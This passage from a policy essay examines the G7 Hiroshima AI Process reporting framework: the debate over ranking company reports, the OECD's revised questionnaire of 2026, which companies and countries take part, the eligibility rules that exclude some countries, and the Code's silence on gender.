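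The objectors have a serious argument that ranking can penalize honesty, since a company that admits to a gap may score lower than one that hides the same gap behind general language. Companies that expect a low score can also stop reporting, and the public would lose what information it has. Ema and colleagues add a version of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. If a rating agency gave points for each mention of an external audit, companies would mention audits more often without necessarily doing more of them. The three academics would rather give companies credit for reporting at all, and judge the content in light of each firm's industry and culture.

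The objections to ranking, however, come from the companies that would be ranked. Bogen and colleagues point out that companies may resist comparison because it would expose weaknesses. They add that a lack of comparison also discourages participation, since a company with strong practices gains little reputation from a report that outsiders cannot tell from a weak company's. A scheme without comparison could therefore lose some of the most careful companies while keeping those that want a logo.

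The two camps are closer on verification. Ema and colleagues call checking the accuracy of disclosed information "a fundamental prerequisite" but would leave audits to bodies outside the Hiroshima process. That is reasonable, provided such bodies exist and companies give them access. A single overall score does seem a poor way to compare participants as different as Microsoft and a Korean preparatory school. Those differences matter much less when comparing specific facts, such as whether an outside group tested a model before release and where it published the results.

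### Scores on other voluntary promises

Researchers have already scored companies on similar promises without asking for their consent. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues graded 16 companies on the eight commitments of 2023, using only what the companies had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

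Because those commitments overlap with the Hiroshima Code, the results suggest that a public promise alone does not produce consistent public evidence of compliance. They do not measure the effect of the Hiroshima process, because the researchers graded companies against a different set of promises and could not know what the same firms would have disclosed without them. A zero on security may also mean that a company protects its model weights well but does not disclose how.

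In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues examined a narrower subject, the safety frameworks that twelve companies published after the Seoul summit. They scored the frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where failures can kill. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best existing practice from all twelve would have reached 52%, which means much of the shortfall came from measures no company had yet promised to take. This study too provides little evidence about the Hiroshima process, because it covers only written plans for severe risks and leaves out most of the Code, including privacy, copyright and watermarking. It also does not test whether companies follow their plans.

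The two studies offer a little evidence on whether ranking companies discourages them from reporting. Both studies graded Anthropic and OpenAI, and the companies still filed new Hiroshima reports in 2026 despite low or uneven marks from outsiders. An official ranking by the OECD might have a stronger effect.

### Which remedies did version 2.0 adopt?

Most of the proposals from Tokyo and Washington were for a clearer form. The OECD adopted many of them in May 2026. Microsoft worked in the informal task force that developed the new version, IT Brief Australia reports. The table compares the main proposals with the OECD's revised questionnaire.

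| Proposal | What version 2.0 does |
|---|---|
| Separate guidance for developers and deployers | Adopted: symbols show which roles each question suits |
| A mix of fixed choices and open questions | Adopted |
| Minimum content for open answers | Partly adopted: respondents must explain who can approve a release, on what evidence, and who is finally accountable for risk |
| A clear line between existing and planned measures | Partly adopted: a few questions allow for it, such as those on AI agents and on telling users about AI |
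| More figures | Partly adopted: respondents can name the metrics they use, but need not give results |
| Answers in the form itself instead of links | Not adopted as a rule: several questions ask for links |
| A statement of the report's intended audience | Not adopted |
| Disclosure of which parts an independent auditor has checked | Not adopted |

The first question is an example of the improvement. Furukawa had complained that he could not tell what "unreasonable risk" meant. The question is now how an organisation sets the threshold at which a severe risk becomes unreasonable. According to the new form, the threshold may concern either a model's capabilities or the scale of possible harm, and companies without formal thresholds can describe how they decide instead. An answer that only names a policy would now look incomplete, although the OECD would still publish it.

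The OECD (2026) describes the resulting information as "comparable". Readers can use the tick-boxes to count how many companies use outside red-teamers, but a box ticked after two days of testing looks the same as one ticked after two months. The new format also makes it harder to compare a company's 2026 answers with those from 2025, because a change in wording may reflect the new form rather than a change in practice. Bogen and colleagues had recommended a stable core of questions partly for this reason.

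The form's most serious omission is a question about whether anyone has audited the report. The form has questions about independent red-teaming and whether national AI safety institutes took part, so readers learn something about who tested the models. A question about audits would add little work, because a company with no audit could answer "none", and it would let readers separate checked statements from unchecked ones without a ranking.

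Bogen and colleagues want governments in the Friends Group, and large companies that deploy AI, to consider counting a meaningful report in a supplier's favour when they award contracts, choose partners or fund projects. This would supply some of the pressure that the Code lacks, since a developer that filed nothing could lose a sale. But buyers would have to judge the quality of the reports. If they gave credit for any report at all, a supplier could qualify with one written in an afternoon using a chatbot.

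## Who takes part, and who is missing?

By 30 November 2026, 44 organisations had filed at least one Hiroshima report. The OECD's public list has 25 reports from the first round, the last from December 2025, and 35 for 2026. Sixteen organisations reported in both rounds, and 19 were new in 2026.

More than half of the newcomers are French. No French organisation reported in the first round, but ten did in 2026, when France held the G7 presidency and the OECD launched version 2.0 in Paris. Eight of the 2026 reports came from Japan, seven from the United States, four from Canada, two from South Korea, and one each from Germany, India, Luxembourg and Romania. The list has never included a British or Italian organisation, although both countries belong to the G7 and Italy held the presidency when ministers decided to monitor the Code.

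Japan started the process, but Japanese companies have added little to the growth in participation. The news report *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026) counts seven Japanese companies among the first 19 respondents in April 2025, and seven again among the 31 organisations with version 2.0 reports online on 2 October 2026.

### The developers the Code was written for

Many of the best-known developers of advanced AI report, but several do not.

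| Developer | First round | Pledged in May 2026 | Report for 2026 by 30 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Very probably | Very probably |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cohere | No | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI21 | Yes | No | No |
| Mistral AI | No | Yes | No |
| Meta | No | No | No |
| xAI | No | No | No |
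| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot | No | No | No |

Six of these developers reported in the first round and five in 2026. The total number of reports rose by ten, and the growth came from other kinds of organisation.

Meta's absence is the hardest to explain because the company, like Mistral AI, sat on the task force that helped design the questionnaire. Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half of the task force's 17 members had filed by late November 2025. Some members were research institutes or nonprofits with no advanced models to report on, but Meta and Mistral AI are the kind of company the Code is about.

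The pledges of May 2026 did not reliably predict who would report. The OECD announced that more than 50 organisations had promised to complete the new form. Six months later, about 20 had done so and 35 had not, including Amazon, SoftBank, Capgemini, Zalando and many French start-ups. Some may still file, since there is no final deadline. Another 14 organisations that were not on the pledge list also reported, including Anthropic, Hitachi and NTT.

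### Do small firms strengthen the scheme?

Large companies dominated the first round. Of the 24 respondents that Bogen and colleagues studied, 18 had at least 250 employees, three had between 50 and 249, and three had fewer than ten.

The researchers heard several reasons why smaller firms stay away. Open-ended questions take time because someone has to decide what to include, and a small firm may have nobody who knows the policy field. Companies that build products on another firm's model often cannot see how the supplier trained or tested the model, so they cannot answer questions about data or risk reduction. Some specialised firms thought the scheme was meant for developers of foundation models. Many deployers had not heard of it or did not see how it applied to them. The small firms that did report stood to gain from the publicity, and some mixed useful answers with promotion.

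Version 2.0 deals with some of these problems through its tick-boxes and its guidance for different roles. New participants in 2026 include RATP, which runs much of Paris's public transport, and the legal research company Jus Mundi.

There is a good case for including organisations that use AI. A model's developer cannot know how every hospital or lender will use it, and much of the harm from AI depends on decisions these users make, such as whether staff review the output. The OECD also expects that reports from firms of all sizes will encourage AI adoption.

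A transport operator's report cannot show whether a new model would help to make a biological weapon. Only a few companies can test for that, and a larger number of participants may hide the absence of some of them. The reporting form has also changed to suit the wider group. Bogen and colleagues had suggested a separate "HAIP-lite" for organisations with limited capacity, so that the OECD would not have to lower its expectations for the main questionnaire, but the OECD kept a single form.

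Having more small firms take part does no harm to the scheme unless people treat their number as evidence that leading developers are taking part. That mistake is easy to make at present because visitors to the OECD's website can search the reports by keyword, country and period, but not by the respondent's size or role. Bogen and colleagues had also recommended searching by size and role.

### From 49 friends to 70

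The number of governments supporting the process has grown faster than the number of companies reporting. Fumio Kishida, then Japan's prime minister, launched the Friends Group on 2 May 2024 with 49 countries and regions, most of them OECD members, according to CSIS. Kenya, Brunei, Nigeria, Israel, Cambodia and Viet Nam joined by the end of that year, according to *News & Updates* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Malaysia, Indonesia and Egypt followed in 2025. By August 2026 the group had 69 countries plus the European Union.

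*Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners' Community* (2025), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists the members as of October 2025. They included India and the United Arab Emirates but not China, Russia, Brazil or South Africa.

To become a member, a government needs to do little more than support "the spirit" of the process. In March 2026, 34 of the 66 members took part in a meeting in Tokyo, with Brazil as an observer, according to *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 2026). The meeting produced an action plan of voluntary projects, mostly workshops, training and websites. The plan lists only four governments as project leaders: Egypt, Japan, Singapore and Thailand (Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, 2026). Companies and international organisations lead most of the work.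 One of the more substantial projects is Japan and Singapore's comparison of the Code with the AI guide of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN).

春夏冬 doubts that adding countries to the Friends Group will by itself produce more reports, and the figures so far support this. Organisations from only 11 countries have filed reports, and none of those countries is in Africa, Latin America or Southeast Asia.

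### The countries whose companies could not report

Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are missing partly because of where they are based. In 2025 the OECD accepted reports only from organisations in countries that belonged to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that had adhered to the OECD's Recommendation on AI, a set of principles first adopted in 2019. China meets none of these conditions, so the three companies could not have reported from their home country.

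The rule also affected countries that support the process. Bogen and colleagues counted 13 Friends Group countries whose organisations it excluded: Brunei, Bulgaria, Cambodia, Croatia, Cyprus, Indonesia, Kenya, Laos, Malaysia, Nigeria, Thailand, the United Arab Emirates and Viet Nam. Bulgaria, Croatia and Cyprus may have qualified through the EU, which has adhered to the Recommendation. Japan was recruiting governments to the group, and nine countries joined between its launch and October 2025. By this count, the rule closed the process's main activity to companies from seven of them.

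Version 2.0 seems to have kept the rule that respondents must be in an eligible jurisdiction. The OECD's guidance still included this requirement in June 2026, after the launch. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* describes the new scheme as open to organisations "across the AI value chain", but that phrase refers to what a company does, not where it is based. None of the organisations on the public list at the end of November came from the 13 countries.

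The OECD may have wanted respondents to come from countries that had accepted its AI principles, on which the reporting scheme builds. A government can make its companies eligible by adhering to the OECD Recommendation that contains those principles, and Indonesia and Thailand are applying for full OECD membership. But the questionnaire is about the Hiroshima Code, which the Friends Group governments already support, and the OECD doesn't verify the answers. It would lose little by admitting companies from all of those countries.

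The exclusion would do more damage if governments began to favour suppliers that had filed reports, which Bogen and colleagues want them to consider. A Kenyan company could then lose a contract with its own government to an American competitor because the OECD would not accept its form. This is a good reason to change the eligibility rule before anyone adopts the procurement proposal. But changing the rule would not be enough to bring in reports from everywhere, since companies in Chile, Mexico and Singapore could already file and none has.

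### Should the G7 write rules for everyone?

In their CSIS paper, Habuka and Socol de la Osa see the G7's narrow membership as an advantage. Rules agreed in the G7 reach most of the industry, and because the members are democracies, they can build a text around human rights and the rule of law as well as safety. The two scholars doubt that larger forums such as the United Nations can focus on common values in the same way.

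Michal Natorski, a political scientist at Maastricht University, provides some evidence for this in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Natorski recounts how Iran and Russia repeatedly tried to obstruct negotiations at UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, over its 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. The G7, by contrast, finished its Code in about five months.

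Natorski also classes the G7 among "restricted" frameworks, in which a country's economic status determines whether it belongs. He writes that only a few states take part continuously in the most important work on AI governance, which leaves many parts of the world with little of it. He credits the Hiroshima process, however, with being fairly open to outsiders, since any like-minded country can join the Friends Group. But these countries joined after the G7 had finished the text, and it is the G7 that has promised to review it.

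In *Diverging paths to AI governance*, Callegari and Alaamer at the World Economic Forum warn that many developing countries "risk being shaped by external standards rather than defining their own". Smaller economies may end up with rules that only partly suit their languages and stage of development. Callegari and Alaamer still recommend the Hiroshima process as a flexible starting point for countries that are building institutions for AI. For most of those countries the process is also an external standard, but this is less serious because it is voluntary, so a government can take what it finds useful and ignore the rest. The Forum belongs to the Partners' Community, the Friends Group's counterpart for companies and other organisations.

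Critics can point to a recent example, the meeting of the G7's digital ministers on 20 October 2026. 春夏冬 reports that the ministers discussed the security of frontier models and named the Hiroshima questionnaire among the existing work they could build on. They also considered a new high-level group to coordinate their response to serious developments. Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea were invited to discuss the other agenda item, the protection of young people online, but not frontier models. All of them except Brazil were Friends Group members. Japan's minister, Hisayuki Fujii, offered to use the Friends Group to spread the G7's values around the world, which suggests that the G7 is mostly meant to influence the group's other members, not be influenced by them.

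China has built alternatives to the Hiroshima process. Its Global AI Governance Initiative, announced in October 2023, stresses national sovereignty and equality between states. A related group of friends at the UN has attracted at least 80 countries, according to Natorski. *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group* (Starr, 2026) reports that China, Russia, Brazil and 26 other countries founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2026. Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos and Malaysia were among the founders. All four also belong to the Hiroshima Friends Group, although their companies could not file Hiroshima reports. They evidently do not regard the Hiroshima process as a reason to stay out of a Chinese-led body, though nothing suggests that they joined because of the eligibility rule.

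Habuka and Socol de la Osa make the stronger case about how the Code began. A small group could quickly write a detailed list of actions for developers, whereas the Bletchley Declaration, which China did sign, has no such list. Their case is weaker now that the G7 presents the process as a common basis for AI governance worldwide. Dangers such as self-replicating models do not depend on where a developer is based, and members of the Friends Group, who support the text, could reasonably expect a say in revising it.

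### Whose concerns the texts leave out

Civil society has a small role in the process. The Partners' Community had 52 members by October 2026, many of them companies. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), based in Washington, was one of the few advocacy groups to join early. CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process* welcomes the company reports but calls on the G7 to turn the principles into enforceable law, arguing that voluntary commitments will not give people's rights enough legal protection.

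Neither the Guiding Principles nor the Code of Conduct mentions gender, according to *The Gender Code* (2025), a study by Jelena Cupać, a researcher at the WZB Berlin Social Science Center. The study examined how the main international texts on AI deal with gender, both through explicit references and through broader ideas, such as fairness, that could cover it. It also found that the Code does not call for diversity in the teams that develop AI.

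The other intergovernmental and EU instruments she discusses in detail all mention gender at least once. The OECD's Recommendation does so in a single passage on inequality, and the Council of Europe's AI treaty requires governments to respect gender equality. The EU AI Act refers to gender in several places. UNESCO's recommendation devotes a policy area to it, including women's pay and their part in developing AI.

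The G7 texts oppose discrimination and harmful bias, and Cupać accepts that this can cover harm to women. One of her examples is an experimental hiring tool that Amazon abandoned in 2018. Amazon had trained it mostly on men's applications, and it marked down CVs that mentioned women's organisations. Under the Code's first action, developers should look for such bias. But a company that tested such a tool only for racial bias could still claim to have followed the Code, because the G7 does not specify which groups to check.

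The comparison with UNESCO counts against the argument that a small group of democracies can say more about shared values. UNESCO's members adopted the fuller text on gender two years before the G7 wrote its Code, despite opposition from Iran and Russia. The comparison is not quite fair to the G7, because UNESCO was writing for governments and covered far more subjects. Still, the G7 Code mentions children but not women. Adding women now would require the agreement of the Trump administration, which Cupać notes has tried to remove references to gender from AI governance.
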